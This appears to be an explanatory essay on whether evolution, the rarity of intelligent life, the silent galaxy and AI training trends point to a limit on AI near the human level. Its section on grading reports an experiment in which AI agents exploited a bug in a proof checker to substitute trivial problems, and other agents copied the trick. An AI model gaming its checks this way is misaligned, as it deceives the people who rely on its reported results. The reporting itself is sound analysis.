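- Intelligence therefore stays at the level where culture takes over, and any intelligent aliens would be about as intelligent as people.

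Culture does not end natural selection. Selection continues whenever people differ genetically in ways that affect how many children they raise, and culture can create such differences. Dairy farming, for example, gave an advantage to adults who could digest milk, so the genes for this spread. Yudkowsky cites a 2007 study by John Hawks and colleagues which suggests that human genetic change has become as much as a hundred times faster since farming began. Much of this change concerned diet and skin color, so it is not evidence that people became more intelligent.

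The timing also fits poorly with Miles's argument. Our ancestors were making stone tools by 2.6 million years ago, and their brains more than doubled in size after that. Knowledge passed from parent to child therefore seems to have increased selection for intelligence for a very long time. Miles could answer that only full language and very large groups count as culture in his sense, but nobody knows when language began, so this version of his argument is hard to test.

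Culture might still have weakened selection for intelligence, since a large society protects people who would not survive alone. Even so, the argument does not imply that every species would develop culture at the same level of intelligence. A species with a different kind of brain, or one that lived in small groups for longer, might be much more intelligent by the time it developed a culture.

Miles limits his conclusion to evolution. He says that people must be "the smartest beings the universe can get to naturally", and he treats advanced AI as a real possibility. Even if he were right about every step, he would have shown only that natural selection stops near the human level, and AI developers do not depend on natural selection.

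### What engineers can do that natural selection cannot

Natural selection can't leap to a very different design, because every stage on the way has to help the organisms that carry it. Freely rotating wheels are very efficient, but they have evolved only a handful of times. One example is in ATP synthase, a molecular machine that cells use to store energy. In larger body parts, a partly formed wheel would be useless. An engineer can imagine the whole wheel and fix flaws in the plan before building anything.

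Selection also spreads improvements slowly. By the formulas above, a 2% improvement has a 4% chance of spreading. Yudkowsky asks readers to imagine what car engines would be like if every 2% improvement since the Model T had faced the same 4% chance and had taken a thousand generations to adopt.

Technology often goes far beyond anything in nature. A discussion on Econlib gives spacecraft, fiber-optic cable and radar as examples. But nobody can build a machine that grows from a single cell and heals its own wounds, and today's computers still use far more energy than the brain for a given amount of computation.

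Yudkowsky concludes that improving intelligence at any level should be no harder for engineers than for natural selection, although selection had a long head start. This would follow if engineers could always fall back on trial and error, but they would have to pay for each trial. Evolution had billions of billions of animals living at the same time, in a real environment that cost nothing to run.

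### What it would cost to repeat evolution

Shulman and Bostrom estimated that price. They were asking whether engineers could produce human-level AI by running evolution again on computers, and they counted only the work done by nervous systems. The world has about 10¹⁹ insects. Giving each one the 100,000 neurons of a fruit fly makes 10²⁴ neurons, and they allowed ten times as many to cover all other animals. A very simple model of a neuron takes about 1,000 operations for each second of its life, and a billion years is about 3 × 10¹⁶ seconds. The total is

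10²⁵ neurons × 1,000 operations per second × 3 × 10¹⁶ seconds ≈ 3 × 10⁴⁴ operations.

To finish the simulation within a year, a computer would have to perform about 10³⁷ operations per second. Shulman and Bostrom give a range of 10³¹ to 10⁴⁴, depending mostly on how detailed the simulated neurons are. The fastest supercomputer when they wrote performed 10¹⁶. Ordinary computers were then becoming ten times as powerful every 6.7 years, and at that rate it would take about 140 years to get from 10¹⁶ to 10³⁷.

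Engineers could simulate evolution with less computation if they did not copy it exactly. They could prevent mutations that are always fatal, use tests that reward only intelligence and make the tests harder step by step. Shulman and Bostrom say these changes could reduce the computation by a factor of 10⁵, 10¹⁰ or 10²⁵, and that they have no good way to tell which. If the factor were 10²⁵, one modern AI chip could finish the calculation in less than a day. But Shulman and Bostrom's total leaves out the computation needed to simulate bodies and surroundings, which could be enormous if these had to be realistic.

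Nearly all of the neurons in the estimate belong to insects and other animals that are not our ancestors. The same method gives a much lower figure for the step from ape to human. Before farming there were fewer than 10⁷ people, each with fewer than 10¹¹ neurons. Even if that many had lived throughout the seven million years since the split from chimpanzees, their brains would have performed only about

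10¹⁸ neurons × 1,000 operations per second × 2.2 × 10¹⁴ seconds ≈ 2 × 10³⁵ operations.

This is less than a billionth of the total, which supports the optimistic reading because it suggests that the step from ape brains to human intelligence was comparatively easy.

AI training has used far less computation than either figure. In *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier*, Kaplan (2026), Anthropic's chief science officer, stated that most of the Claude models the company released in 2026 took fewer than 10²⁶ operations to train, including some that set new records. He credits rapid progress in algorithms, according to Radar Digital's *Anthropic compares Claude training with OpenAI's* (2026). The 10²⁶ figure includes the later stages of training, according to *backslashN's Shortform* (backslashN, 2026), a post on the forum LessWrong. One reader replied that the largest models,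 such as Claude Fable, may have used more, and suggested a tentative figure of 3 × 10²⁶.

A factor of three hardly matters, because the estimate for evolution is about 3 × 10¹⁸ times as large as 10²⁶, and the estimate for the step from ape to human is about two billion times as large. With far less computation than either estimate, developers have made systems that match experts at many tasks, though not yet at open-ended work. This is strong evidence against the assumption, in the skeptical reading, that designers need anything like as much effort as evolution did.

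### What AI borrows from people

The comparison makes AI progress look more impressive than it is, because AI developers started from a more advanced point than evolution did. In pretraining, the first and broadest stage of training, a model learns to predict text, and people wrote nearly all of that text. It contains their discoveries without most of the failed attempts that led to them. Mathematicians took many centuries to develop calculus, but a student can now learn it from a textbook in a few months. The designers of AI systems also had human brains, which evolution had already produced.

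People also build on what came before them. Each person inherits genes that took billions of years to evolve and grows up among people who already know a great deal. At 10¹⁵ operations per second, Carlsmith's best guess for what would match the brain, a person's brain does about 10²⁴ operations' worth of work by the age of thirty. That is a hundred times less than 10²⁶, but it understates what it took to create human intelligence because it leaves out the evolution and earlier learning that each person relies on.

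This gives a rough estimate of the computation it took to produce human culture. About 100 billion people have ever lived, and at 10²⁴ operations each, their thinking took about 10³⁵ operations, a billion times the computation used to train a typical Claude model. The estimate is too high, since most of those thoughts never reached a book or a website and many people died young. Still, AI training takes comparatively little computation partly because people had already done so much of the work.

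A model has no similar store of knowledge from a more intelligent species to learn from, although it can combine the skills of experts in every field and so know more than any one of them. The ease of getting close to human level is therefore weak evidence that going well beyond it will also be easy.

Developers can improve a model without teaching it more human text. After pretraining, they use reinforcement learning, in which the model attempts tasks and training strengthens whatever led to good results. As an example, Radar Digital cites Kaplan's data on three successive versions of Claude Sonnet, which predicted text almost equally well after pretraining but scored 130, 133 and 140 on Anthropic's index of overall ability. These versions were still below human level at many tasks, so they don't show how well reinforcement learning works beyond that level.

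Even if developers had nothing to borrow, they would start from a system near the human level rather than from the first nerve cells. The closest evolutionary comparison is the step from ape to human, which corresponds to at most about 2 × 10³⁵ operations. If effective compute kept growing tenfold a year, as Genewein and colleagues estimate it has, developers could match that figure in a little over nine years. But much of this growth comes from rising investment and better algorithms for today's kind of training, and those algorithms might not reduce the compute an evolutionary search needs.

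Our ancestors had no smarter species to learn from either. They worked out farming, writing and calculus over about 300,000 years by trying things and keeping what worked. AI systems could try things much faster, at least where they don't have to wait for physical processes, but developers would have to pay for the failed attempts as well as the successful ones.

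## What the rarity of human-level intelligence suggests

Evolution produced human-level intelligence on Earth, but this may have been a fluke. The biologist Ernst Mayr pointed out that about 50 billion species have lived here and that only one developed intelligence of this kind. Astronomers have found no sign of another civilization. A skeptic can conclude that human-level intelligence is very hard to produce, and that far greater intelligence must be harder still.

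Biologists, physicists and philosophers have argued about the first conclusion for decades. Far fewer have examined the second, although it is the one that matters for superintelligence.

### One species in 50 billion

Mayr used the figure in a debate with the astronomer Carl Sagan, which Snyder-Beattie, Sandberg and colleagues (2021) recount in *The Timing of Evolutionary Transitions Suggests Intelligent Life is Rare*. Sagan replied that many unlikely paths can add up to a likely result. If there were a million independent paths to intelligence, each with a one-in-a-million chance, at least one would succeed about 63% of the time.

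Species are also not independent attempts at human-level intelligence, because the first to reach it changes the planet for all the others. Humans have caused mass extinctions and occupied the niche that a second toolmaking species would need. Shulman and Bostrom point out that if this is typical, most civilizations will find no equally intelligent species on their planet, even where intelligence evolves easily.

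*A reassessment of the "hard-steps" model for the evolution of intelligent life* (Mills, Macalady and colleagues, 2024) raises the same possibility and also questions how special people are. Crows make tools, wolves follow another animal's gaze, and most of the abilities behind human technology exist in some form in other species. But no other living species has combined these abilities into anything like science.

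Humans are the only species on Earth with human-level intelligence, which is weak evidence that such intelligence is hard to evolve. The long time it took to appear and the apparent absence of other civilizations are better evidence, but both are easy to misinterpret.

### Why every civilization finds that intelligence evolved

Optimists about AI, by contrast, have often argued that intelligence can't be too hard for engineers to produce, since evolution, a blind process, produced it in humans.

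Shulman and Bostrom test this argument with two scenarios. In the first, good designs for intelligence are easy to find, and human-level intelligence develops on most planets with life. In the second, such designs are so scarce that it develops on only one in 10¹⁰⁰⁰ planets with life. The observable universe has roughly 10²⁴ stars, so in the second scenario human-level intelligence is unlikely to exist anywhere unless the whole universe is far larger than the part we can observe.

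In both scenarios, every civilization would find that intelligence had evolved on its planet. This is an observation selection effect, a bias in evidence that arises because only certain outcomes leave anyone to observe them. The effect can hide the role of luck in astronomy as well as in biology. *Observer selection effects* mentions an unusually stable star, a stabilizing moon and a giant planet that deflects comets as coincidences that every intelligent species might have needed to evolve.

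In *What can evolution tell us about the feasibility of artificial intelligence?*, Shulman compares intelligence with sonar, which bats and dolphins use to navigate. People could exist on a planet where sonar never evolved, so finding it on Earth is evidence about how often it evolves. If it seemed equally likely at first that sonar evolves on 1% of planets with civilizations or on all of them, finding it on Earth would make the second possibility 100 times as likely as the first. Finding intelligence on Earth doesn't provide similar evidence, because any observer is certain to find intelligence on their own planet.

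Sagan had also told Mayr that people should either treat Earth as an average planet or stop extrapolating from it. But Earth could be average among planets with civilizations and still be extremely unusual among all planets. The selection effect therefore weakens the optimists' argument. It doesn't support the skeptic either, since our history would look the same if intelligence evolved easily.

### Whether existing is itself evidence

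This reasoning assumes that a person learns nothing about the two scenarios merely from existing. Philosophers disagree about that, as Shulman and Bostrom explain with a thought experiment. God tosses a fair coin and creates ten people if it lands heads or a thousand if tails. Each person wakes up alone in a numbered room, knows the setup, and then learns that their room number is ten or lower.

Under the self-sampling assumption, people should reason as if they were each chosen at random from all the observers in some group, such as all intelligent beings. Before seeing the room number, each person should think heads and tails equally likely. A low number is certain after heads but has only a 1% chance after tails, so seeing one makes heads 100 times as likely as tails, or about 99% likely.

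Under the self-indication assumption, people should also favor hypotheses in proportion to how many observers would exist if each were true. Before learning their room number, each person should think tails 100 times as likely as heads, because tails creates 100 times as many people. Learning that the number is low cancels this out and leaves the two equally likely.

| | Before seeing the room number | After learning it is ten or lower |
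|---|---|---|
| Self-sampling | Heads 50% | Heads about 99% |
| Self-sampling with self-indication | Heads about 1% | Heads 50% |

The relative likelihood of the two scenarios about intelligence depends heavily on which assumption we choose. Under self-sampling, our existence doesn't favor either scenario, because every civilization in both finds that it evolved. Under self-indication, the first scenario becomes about 10¹⁰⁰⁰ times as likely as the second, because it contains that many times as many civilizations like ours. Biological evidence favoring the second scenario by a trillion trillion to one would make practically no difference to that conclusion.

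Self-indication would refute the first half of the skeptic's argument almost regardless of the evidence, which is a reason to distrust it. It also implies that anyone who gives even a tiny probability to a universe with infinitely many people like us must become certain of it. Snyder-Beattie and colleagues object that it would undermine any scientific result that implied fewer observers. Its defenders accept these consequences, and the question is unsettled. The fairest test of the skeptic's argument is therefore to use self-sampling and look for evidence that the selection effect can't produce.

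### Abilities that evolved more than once

Our existence guarantees that intelligence evolved in our ancestors, but not that it also evolved in crows or octopuses. The last common ancestor of people and octopuses lived at least 560 million years ago and was a tiny wormlike animal with an extremely simple nervous system. Octopuses still developed large nervous systems, good memories and the use of tools. The ancestors of crows separated from ours about 300 million years ago, and those of elephants about 100 million. Shulman and Bostrom describe a crow named Betty that, without training, bent a straight wire into a hook to lift a bucket of food out of a tube. Dolphins are also intelligent and outside our line of descent.

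This is good evidence that getting from a worm's abilities to a crow's doesn't require extraordinary luck. If it did, we should expect to find abilities like a crow's only among our own ancestors.

The evidence is incomplete and can mislead, because all these animals inherited features from the same distant ancestor. Eyes, for example, evolved in many separate lines, but all of them use proteins called opsins, and some of the genes that control eye growth already existed in the common ancestor. Early nerve cells might likewise have had some rare property that later made intelligence possible.

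A crow's brain might also work in a way that can't be extended to human-level thinking, just as a chess program can't be extended to other subjects. No other evolutionary line has reached the human level, so the last steps to that level could still have needed luck. The timing of evolution is one way to check this.

### The hard-steps model

In 1983 the physicist Brandon Carter noticed that intelligent life took about four billion years to evolve on Earth, which is roughly as long as the planet can support life. This seems like a coincidence, because biology determines the first of these times and the physics of the Sun largely determines the second.

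Carter considered how long intelligence would take to evolve on a typical planet that stayed habitable forever. If the answer were a few million years, we should expect to find ourselves on a much younger Earth. It could be a few billion years, but that would be a coincidence, since it could just as well be a thousand or a trillion times longer. If it were far longer than any planet stays habitable, intelligence would evolve on very few planets, and often late in their habitable period. Carter preferred this explanation.

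He supposed that evolution had to pass one or more hard steps, transitions so unlikely that each would be expected to take longer than a planet stays habitable. The economist Robin Hanson later found, as he describes in *New Hard Steps Results*, that on planets where evolution passes every hard step in time, each one takes about the same time on average, however hard it is.

In Hanson's example, a person has one hour to open five locks by random guessing. The locks normally take an average of 0.01, 0.1, 1, 10 and 100 hours. Most attempts fail, but in those that open all five locks in time, the two easiest take an average of about 0.01 and 0.08 hours. The other three take 0.20, 0.24 and 0.24 hours, and the average time left at the end is also 0.24 hours. Someone who heard only about the successes could not tell the 10-hour lock from the 100-hour one.

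This happens because a very unlikely event has almost the same chance of occurring in any part of a short period. If a step would normally take a trillion years, its chance of happening in a given million years hardly changes over the life of a planet. The same is true if it would take a trillion trillion years. So if *n* hard steps all happen within a habitable period *T*, their dates are spread like *n* points placed on a line at random. The points divide the line into *n* + 1 pieces, including the one left over at the end, so

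average gap = *T* ÷ (*n* + 1).

Earth is about 4.5 billion years old and may stay habitable for complex life for another billion, so *T* is about 5.5 billion years. With five hard steps, the average gap is 5.5 ÷ 6, or about 917 million years, which is close to the billion years that remain.

Carter first suggested only one or two hard steps, because he thought life on Earth could continue until the Sun ran out of fuel. He raised the number in *Five or six step scenario for evolution?* (2007), which assumed that life had less time left. In *The great filter, branching histories, and unlikely events* (2012), the statistician David Aldous answered the objection that evolution could have reached intelligence by many different paths, showing mathematically that allowing for them doesn't undermine the model.

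### The last six million years

The model also shows how unlikely a very short gap is. The chance that a given gap is no longer than *g* is

1 − (1 − *g*/*T*)ⁿ.

Our ancestors split from those of chimpanzees about six million years ago. With five hard steps, the chance that a given gap is that short is 1 − (1 − 6/5,500)⁵, or about 0.5%. The table gives the results for other numbers of steps. Its last column shows how often the final step would come at least a billion years before the habitable period ends, as it seems to have done on Earth.

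| Hard steps | Average gap (million years) | Chance that a given gap is 6 million years or less | Chance of finishing a billion years early |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 2,750 | 0.1% | 82% |
| 2 | 1,833 | 0.2% | 67% |
| 5 | 917 | 0.5% | 37% |
| 7 | 688 | 0.8% | 25% |
| 12 | 423 | 1.3% | 9% |

If two hard steps had occurred since the split from chimpanzees, they would be less than six million years apart, which is very unlikely under the model. One hard step in that time is still possible, because intelligence could have appeared soon after the last hard step. Shulman and Bostrom conclude that there was at most one. Shulman extends this to the whole history of primates, though with less certainty. Primates appeared 55 to 85 million years ago, and the chance of two hard steps being that close together is about 5% to 7.5%.

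Hanson doubts that there was even one hard step in this period. In *Two Types of Future Filters*, he argues that brains have grown too steadily over the last half billion years for large brains to have been one. Language is a more plausible candidate. Snyder-Beattie and colleagues suggest that it might have needed a particular combination of genetic changes that were useless separately. If it took 40 such changes and each had an even chance of being present, the chance of having all of them would be about one in a trillion. Other researchers think language evolved gradually and was useful at every stage, in which case it didn't depend on such an unlikely combination.

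The result matters for the evidence in the previous section, where steady brain growth in our ancestors suggested that intelligence was not becoming much harder to improve. The growth since the split from chimpanzees probably wasn't a long run of luck that we see only because observers are bound to find such a history. Selection effects can hide only a few lucky steps. Shulman and Bostrom point out that these effects could not have sped up hundreds or thousands of separate improvements on the way to human intelligence.

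The 0.5% figure depends on the simplest version of the model, in which no step is ever undone. In *Catastrophe risk can accelerate unlikely evolutionary transitions*, Snyder-Beattie and Bonsall add catastrophes that can set evolution back. If catastrophes often wipe out earlier progress, the planets that complete every step will tend to be those where the steps happened quickly. Several hard steps could then be closer together than the simple model predicts.

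### Rare luck or a slow planet

Snyder-Beattie and colleagues used the dates of the transitions to estimate how unlikely each one was. Their main list has four: the origin of life, complex cells, sexual reproduction and intelligence. They began by assuming almost nothing about how long each would normally take, treating every tenfold range between the time a bacterium needs to divide and 10¹⁹ years as equally likely. They then used the dates to update these probabilities and corrected for the selection effect.

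The study found that intelligent life is probably extremely rare. In one version with all four transitions, the probability that an Earth-like planet has less than a 1% chance of producing intelligence rose from 82% to 99.97%. The probability that the chance is below one in 10²⁴ rose from 29% to 89%. If the chance is that low, we are probably alone in the observable universe.

These figures depend heavily on the starting assumptions. If a step is hard, the dates fit a waiting time of a trillion years as well as one of a trillion trillion years, so the longest waiting time the researchers allow largely determines how rare intelligence appears. They say only unrealistically low limits would make intelligence appear common. The self-indication assumption would also reverse the result.

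Mills and colleagues (*Science Advances*, 2025) propose that there may have been no hard steps, and that intelligence came late because Earth took a long time to become suitable for it. People need at least 53% to 59% of today's oxygen level to live somewhere permanently, and open fires need about 88%. Oxygen has stayed near its present level only for about the last 400 million years, so Earth was unsuitable for human life for roughly the first 91% of its history.

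They also doubt that events that seem to have happened only once were so unlikely. Earlier examples may have died out without leaving a trace, or the first success may have prevented others. Biologists long thought that complex cells had acquired photosynthesis from bacteria only once, more than a billion years ago, but then learned that an amoeba called *Paulinella* had done something similar about 100 million years ago. Only three living species of photosynthetic *Paulinella* are known. If they had lived and died out a billion years earlier, scientists would probably never have known about them.

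In his reply, *Life Without Hard Steps?*, Hanson accepts that any one of the transitions could have waited for oxygen or some other condition. But he thinks a theory without hard steps leaves too much to coincidence, since the main transitions are roughly evenly spaced and the time left for life on Earth is about as long as the gaps between them. The five transitions that Mills and colleagues consider are on average 840 million years apart, close to the 917 million that the hard-steps model predicts. This match supports the model less than it appears to, because people choose which transitions to list after seeing the dates, and some writers use even spacing to decide which ones to include.

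Snyder-Beattie and colleagues also tried a version of their model in which two of the transitions could not begin until oxygen levels rose. This lowered the probability of extreme rarity, but the model still gave a probability of more than 60% to odds below one in a trillion. That result again depends on allowing for very long waiting times. Mills and colleagues don't claim to have disproved the hard-steps model, and the evidence so far fits both explanations. If telescopes eventually show that life and oxygen-rich air are common on Earth-like planets, the early transitions can't have been very hard.

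### Whether rarity says anything about the next step

Even if almost no living planet ever produces human-level intelligence, as the skeptic claims, that alone doesn't make superintelligence harder to achieve from human-level AI. The skeptic's argument also needs the premise that whatever made human-level intelligence rare will block the next step too, and will block designers as well as evolution.

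Many of the proposed hard steps in the evolution of intelligence are irrelevant to whether AI can go far beyond human level. The origin of life and the first complex cells may have been extraordinarily unlikely, but AI developers don't have to repeat them. If those were the only hard steps, the rarity of human-level intelligence gives no evidence about how hard it is to improve on it.

The rarity of human-level intelligence could suggest a limit on AI only if it came from a hard step in the design of minds, such as the first nerve cells or the ability to use language. But human-level AI would already be past any such step or would have found a way around it. Language may have needed a one-in-a-trillion coincidence to evolve, yet AI models learn it from human text. Even if human-level intelligence was very unlikely to evolve, that doesn't mean there is another hard step beyond it.

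Passing one hard step might even make later improvements easy. *Computation complexity of AGI design* describes a hypothetical brain with a hard part that can appear only by extraordinary luck and an easy part that ordinary selection can improve. Until the hard part appears, a crude substitute does its job. Once it appears, improvements to the easy part may be much more useful than before. In that case, human-level intelligence would be extremely rare, but going beyond it could be fairly easy.

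Human anatomy is weak evidence that the last stretch of evolution toward human intelligence involved no major redesign. Yudkowsky points out that human brains look much like enlarged chimpanzee brains, with a bigger front part and probably many small adjustments. But the fine structure could have changed in an important way that isn't visible in the overall shape.

The skeptic could reply that no species has gone beyond the human level, which suggests that the next step is harder than all the earlier ones. But modern humans appeared too recently for evolution to have taken even an easy next step. And whether that step is easy or nearly impossible, we should expect to be at about the lowest level of intelligence at which anyone can ask these questions, because the first species to reach that level will start asking them. This point is separate from Miles's argument that culture stops natural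 selection at our level.

The extra premise would be plausible if every large gain in intelligence needed a new piece of extraordinary luck. Evidence from animals and from timing suggests that not every gain below the human level did. Crows and octopuses evolved intelligence separately, and there was probably no more than one hard step in the last six million years. There could still be a hard step just above the human level, since our evolution has not gone that far. But there is no particular reason to expect one, and designers would not have to search for it blindly, as evolution does.

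### The silent galaxy

The absence of visible civilizations could give the skeptic more direct evidence. In 1950 the physicist Enrico Fermi asked, "where is everybody?" Even slow spacecraft could cross the Milky Way in about 100 million years, and the galaxy is about 10 billion years old. A superintelligence should find such journeys easier than people would, so if many civilizations had built one, some might have spread far enough for us to notice.

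The Great Filter is Hanson's name for everything that stands between lifeless matter and a visible, expanding civilization. Scientists still debate it, and *The Great Filter* (Wilman, Nicholson and Haqq-Misra, 2026) reports a discussion of it at an astronomy symposium. The filter might be mostly behind us, so that very few planets ever reach human-level intelligence. Or it might be ahead of us, so that many reach that level but almost none go on to spread through space, and only this second possibility counts against superintelligence.

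How much the silence tells us depends on the number of civilizations that have had a chance to break it. Suppose that *N* civilizations near enough to notice have reached the human level, and that each has a chance *p* of producing a superintelligence that we could see. The chance that we see none is

(1 − *p*)ᴺ.

If *p* is 1% and there have been a thousand such civilizations, the chance of silence is about 0.004%, so silence would be strong evidence that *p* is lower. With ten civilizations, the chance of silence is about 90%, and with none it is 100% whatever *p* is.

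The two halves of the skeptic's rarity argument conflict. If human-level intelligence is extremely rare, nobody nearby has tried to build superintelligence, so an empty sky is no evidence about whether it can be done. The empty sky becomes evidence only if human-level intelligence is common, but then the claim that intelligence is hard to produce is false. The theory without hard steps faces the same trade-off. In *Life Without Hard Steps?*, Hanson points out that if nothing before the human level was very unlikely, some very large obstacle must come after it.

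Even then, the silence need not mean that superintelligence is unachievable. Civilizations might destroy themselves first, travel between stars might be impractical, or superintelligences might stay at home. An AI that replaced its builders would not explain the silence, because the AI could spread through space in their place. Mills and colleagues add that most scientists who search for alien signals don't find the silence puzzling, because they have examined so little of the sky.

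The skeptic can draw a stronger argument from the absence of visible alien civilizations by adopting the self-indication assumption, which favors theories with many civilizations at our level. If there are many and we see none, something must stop nearly all of them from spreading. Shulman and Bostrom report Katja Grace's argument that this should make people less confident that AI will become powerful enough to travel between stars, because such AI would be good at overcoming obstacles to spreading. How much less confident depends on how likely the other explanations for the lack of spreading are.

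They also think another consequence of self-indication may make Grace's argument irrelevant. If computer simulations of brains could be conscious, an advanced civilization could simulate far more people than ever evolved. Self-indication would then strongly favor the theory that we are in such a simulation. If we are, the sky outside the simulation need not be empty like ours, and the world there would probably contain very advanced AI.

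## Whether AI progress slows near the human level

Evolution can't show whether there is a barrier just above the human level, but AI programs have already passed the best people at particular tasks. If the human level were a special point for machines, these programs' progress should have slowed or stopped as they reached it.

### How long AI took to cross the human range

AI Impacts' *Range of human performance* is an index to histories of how long programs took to get from the level of a human beginner to that of the best people. Programs took decades in draughts (checkers), chess, Go and StarCraft (a computer war game), but only three years in image recognition.

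| Task | Beginner level | Level of the best people | Time between |
|---|---|---|---|
| Draughts | 1956, Arthur Samuel's program | 1994, Chinook | 38 years |
| Chess | 1948, Alan Turing and David Champernowne's program | 1997, Deep Blue | 49 years |
| Go | late 1980s, several programs | 2016, AlphaGo | about 30 years |
| StarCraft | 1998, the game's own computer opponents | 2019, AlphaStar | 21 years |
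| Image recognition | 2012, AlexNet | 2015, ResNet | 3 years |

Turing and Champernowne had to work out their program's moves by hand, because no computer in 1948 could run it.

The figures for images come from AI Impacts' *Time for AI to cross the human performance range in ImageNet* (2020). ImageNet is a collection of labeled photographs, and a program gets five guesses at what each one shows. The median of five untrained people was right 81% of the time, and the better of two trained people was right 94.9% of the time. Counting from an early system in 1998, programs took 14 years to pass the untrained people and three more to pass the better of the two trained people.

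None of these programs got stuck at the level of the best people. Draughts programs kept improving until 2007, when one could play perfectly. Image recognition improved more slowly after 2015, but by then the best program was wrong only 4.5% of the time, so little was left to improve. However, these are all tasks at which AI succeeded, and each has a right answer or a clear winner. AI could still hit a barrier in other kinds of work.

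### How wide the human range is

*Making or breaking a thinking machine* (Grace, 2015) describes and rejects an old argument that AI should pass through the human range almost at once. According to this argument, the least and most intelligent people must be very close together on a scale of all possible minds, because their brains have nearly the same design.

She imagines a yard full of rocket cars. Some go hundreds of miles an hour, while others barely move because of faults such as a broken fuel tank. A mechanic could fix a slow car in an afternoon, because most of the work of designing a fast car has already gone into it. Someone inventing the car from nothing, who has just got it to go two miles an hour, might need another two centuries to make it fast.

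People may differ in the same way. Harmful mutations keep appearing and natural selection keeps removing them, so some people always carry more of them than others. This could produce a wide range of ability no matter how hard it is to improve the brain's design. Grace concludes that we can infer little from the similarity of human brains about how quickly AI will cross the human range. Programs took decades to cross it in games, which supports her conclusion.

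Her objection is about speed; she still thinks AI far beyond human ability is likely. If the most intelligent people are those in whom the human design works best, the limits on their intelligence may not apply to a different design.

### Systems that learn from human work

The main reasons to expect a stall at the human level come from how developers train AI. One is Acemoglu's argument that AI can't surpass human performance by imitating people. For example, the best prediction of a mediocre chess player's next move is often a mediocre move.

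Even so, a model trained only to predict people's moves can play somewhat better than they do. In 2024 Edwin Zhang and colleagues trained a model on chess games between players rated no higher than 1,000, a weak amateur level, and it played at about 1,500. Different players make different mistakes, so the move most of them would choose is often better than an individual player's move. Choosing the most common move doesn't help when everyone makes the same mistake.

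To go much further, a system needs something to learn from besides human examples. AlphaGo first learned from thousands of games between people. Its successor AlphaZero started with only the rules and learned by playing against itself. Its neural network suggested promising moves, and a search looked ahead to find which worked best. Training then adjusted the network to suggest those moves immediately, which gave the next search a better starting point. Because AlphaZero didn't learn from human games, nothing in the process would make it stop at the human level. *But aren't there big obstacles to reaching superintelligence?*, another online supplement to Yudkowsky and Soares's book, points out that the same method also worked for chess and shogi, a Japanese board game.

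Reinforcement learning lets language models do something similar when a computer can check their answers. The checker accepts a correct answer whether or not any person could have found it. But the model has to succeed occasionally to learn. If it has a one-in-a-thousand chance of solving a problem, 5,000 attempts will give it about five successes. If its chance is one in a billion, it will almost certainly have none. Developers therefore need problems just beyond what the model can already do, and harder ones as it improves.

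### Running out of human text

Models have grown faster than the supply of new text, and Genewein and colleagues cite an estimate that developers could run out of suitable human text within this decade. If models depended on human text, progress might stop once they had learned most of what people have written.

Models can write unlimited amounts of text, but simply training new models on it tends to make them worse. One reason is that rare information disappears. Suppose a fact appears on one page in a thousand, and each new model learns from a thousand pages that the previous one wrote. There is a 37% chance that none of those pages contains the fact, in which case no later model can learn it from the previous model's pages.

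Developers can avoid this by improving the text before they train on it. For example, a model can spend hours on each problem and keep only the solutions that pass a check. A successor trained on these solutions can then attempt harder problems. AlphaZero used its search in much the same way.

Simulations are another source of training data. DeepMind's Adaptive Agent learned from an enormous set of automatically generated tasks, and an automatic process continually selected which of its experiences to train on. Developers can generate more of this data with more computing power, so it need not run out when human text does. Genewein and colleagues say that the later stages of training, which often use artificial tasks, have begun to overtake pretraining as the largest use of computing power. They think a shortage of data may slow progress without stopping it. Their view is most convincing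 for tasks that developers can simulate or check.

### The abstraction barrier

More data might not help if AI systems can't form fundamentally new concepts. Alexander Lerchner, one of the DeepMind study's authors, proposed this possible limit, which the study calls the abstraction barrier. People worked out concepts such as force from what they saw and felt, then wrote about them. A language model learns these concepts from the writing, so it may be able to combine them in new ways but unable to form fundamentally new ones.

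Genewein and colleagues illustrate this with a thought experiment about a modern model trained on as much text as today's models, but with only the scientific knowledge people had before Isaac Newton. It would know nothing of calculus, universal gravitation or electromagnetism. They think it very unlikely that such a model could reason its way to general relativity, let alone quantum mechanics. If so, today's models might be doing well on tests because they have mastered human knowledge, and their progress could slow once they had to go beyond it.

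But no person who had read only those texts could have worked out general relativity either. Newton published his laws in 1687 and Einstein completed his theory in 1915. In between, many people invented new mathematics and made new measurements. In 1859, for example, Urbain Le Verrier reported that Mercury's orbit was shifting slightly more than Newton's laws could explain. Nobody could have discovered this from older books alone. A fair test would give the AI system instruments and let many copies work for a long time.

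Lerchner also expects the barrier for a philosophical reason. *The Abstraction Fallacy* (2026), a paper about whether AI can be conscious, argues that physical processes count as computation only when an "experiencing cognitive agent" divides them into meaningful states. On this view, a computer can handle symbols, but something with experience has to connect them to the world.

Even if this is true of consciousness, it may not limit what AI can achieve. People have already decided what the readings of a telescope or thermometer mean, and an AI system could look for new patterns in those readings. Whether it would find good new concepts depends on how well it learns, and the argument about meaning doesn't settle that.

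If the barrier is real, AI might get past it by learning from raw observations and testing its ideas in experiments. Genewein and colleagues point out that this could limit progress to the speed of empirical science, which would slow AI's improvement without capping how capable it could become.

### Grading answers that nobody can check

Developers can improve a system only if they can tell better answers from worse ones. Experts can judge work below or near their own level, but may not recognize an excellent answer that they don't understand. Genewein and colleagues use the term "evaluation problem" for the lack of reliable tests of general ability above the human level. This problem is the best reason to expect progress to stall near the human level, because that is where human graders become unreliable.

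Small errors in grading matter more as problems get harder. Suppose a model makes a million attempts at a problem and only one is right. If the grader accepts the right answer but also one in 10,000 of the wrong ones, it will accept about 100 wrong answers along with the right one. Training on these would mostly teach the model to give wrong answers that the grader accepts.

AI agents have already exploited flaws in the systems that check their work. Genewein and colleagues describe an experiment in which agents had to prove increasingly hard mathematical statements at a simulated conference. One agent found a bug in the automatic proof checker that let it replace a problem with a trivial one, and other agents soon copied the trick. Some agents objected, tried to warn the organizers and eventually staged a boycott, but they could not stop the cheating.

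In many fields, checking an answer is far easier than finding it. A computer might need years to find the two prime numbers whose product is a given large number, but it can multiply them in an instant. Mathematicians can write proofs in a programming language called Lean, which lets a computer check every step. A person then only has to check that the theorem in the program is the intended one.

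Turning an ordinary proof into such code used to take experts a very long time. Quanta Magazine's *Transformation*, a column on mathematics and AI, describes how quickly this changed in 2026. In September a group of Anthropic's agents converted the proof of Fermat's Last Theorem in 11 days, producing about 13 million lines of code. By November the company could do it in 30 hours. The startup Axiom Math converted the classification of finite simple groups, a proof spread over tens of thousands of pages that nobody had fully understood. It found 96 correctable errors in 47 published papers, which shows that AI can help check work too long for any person to check.

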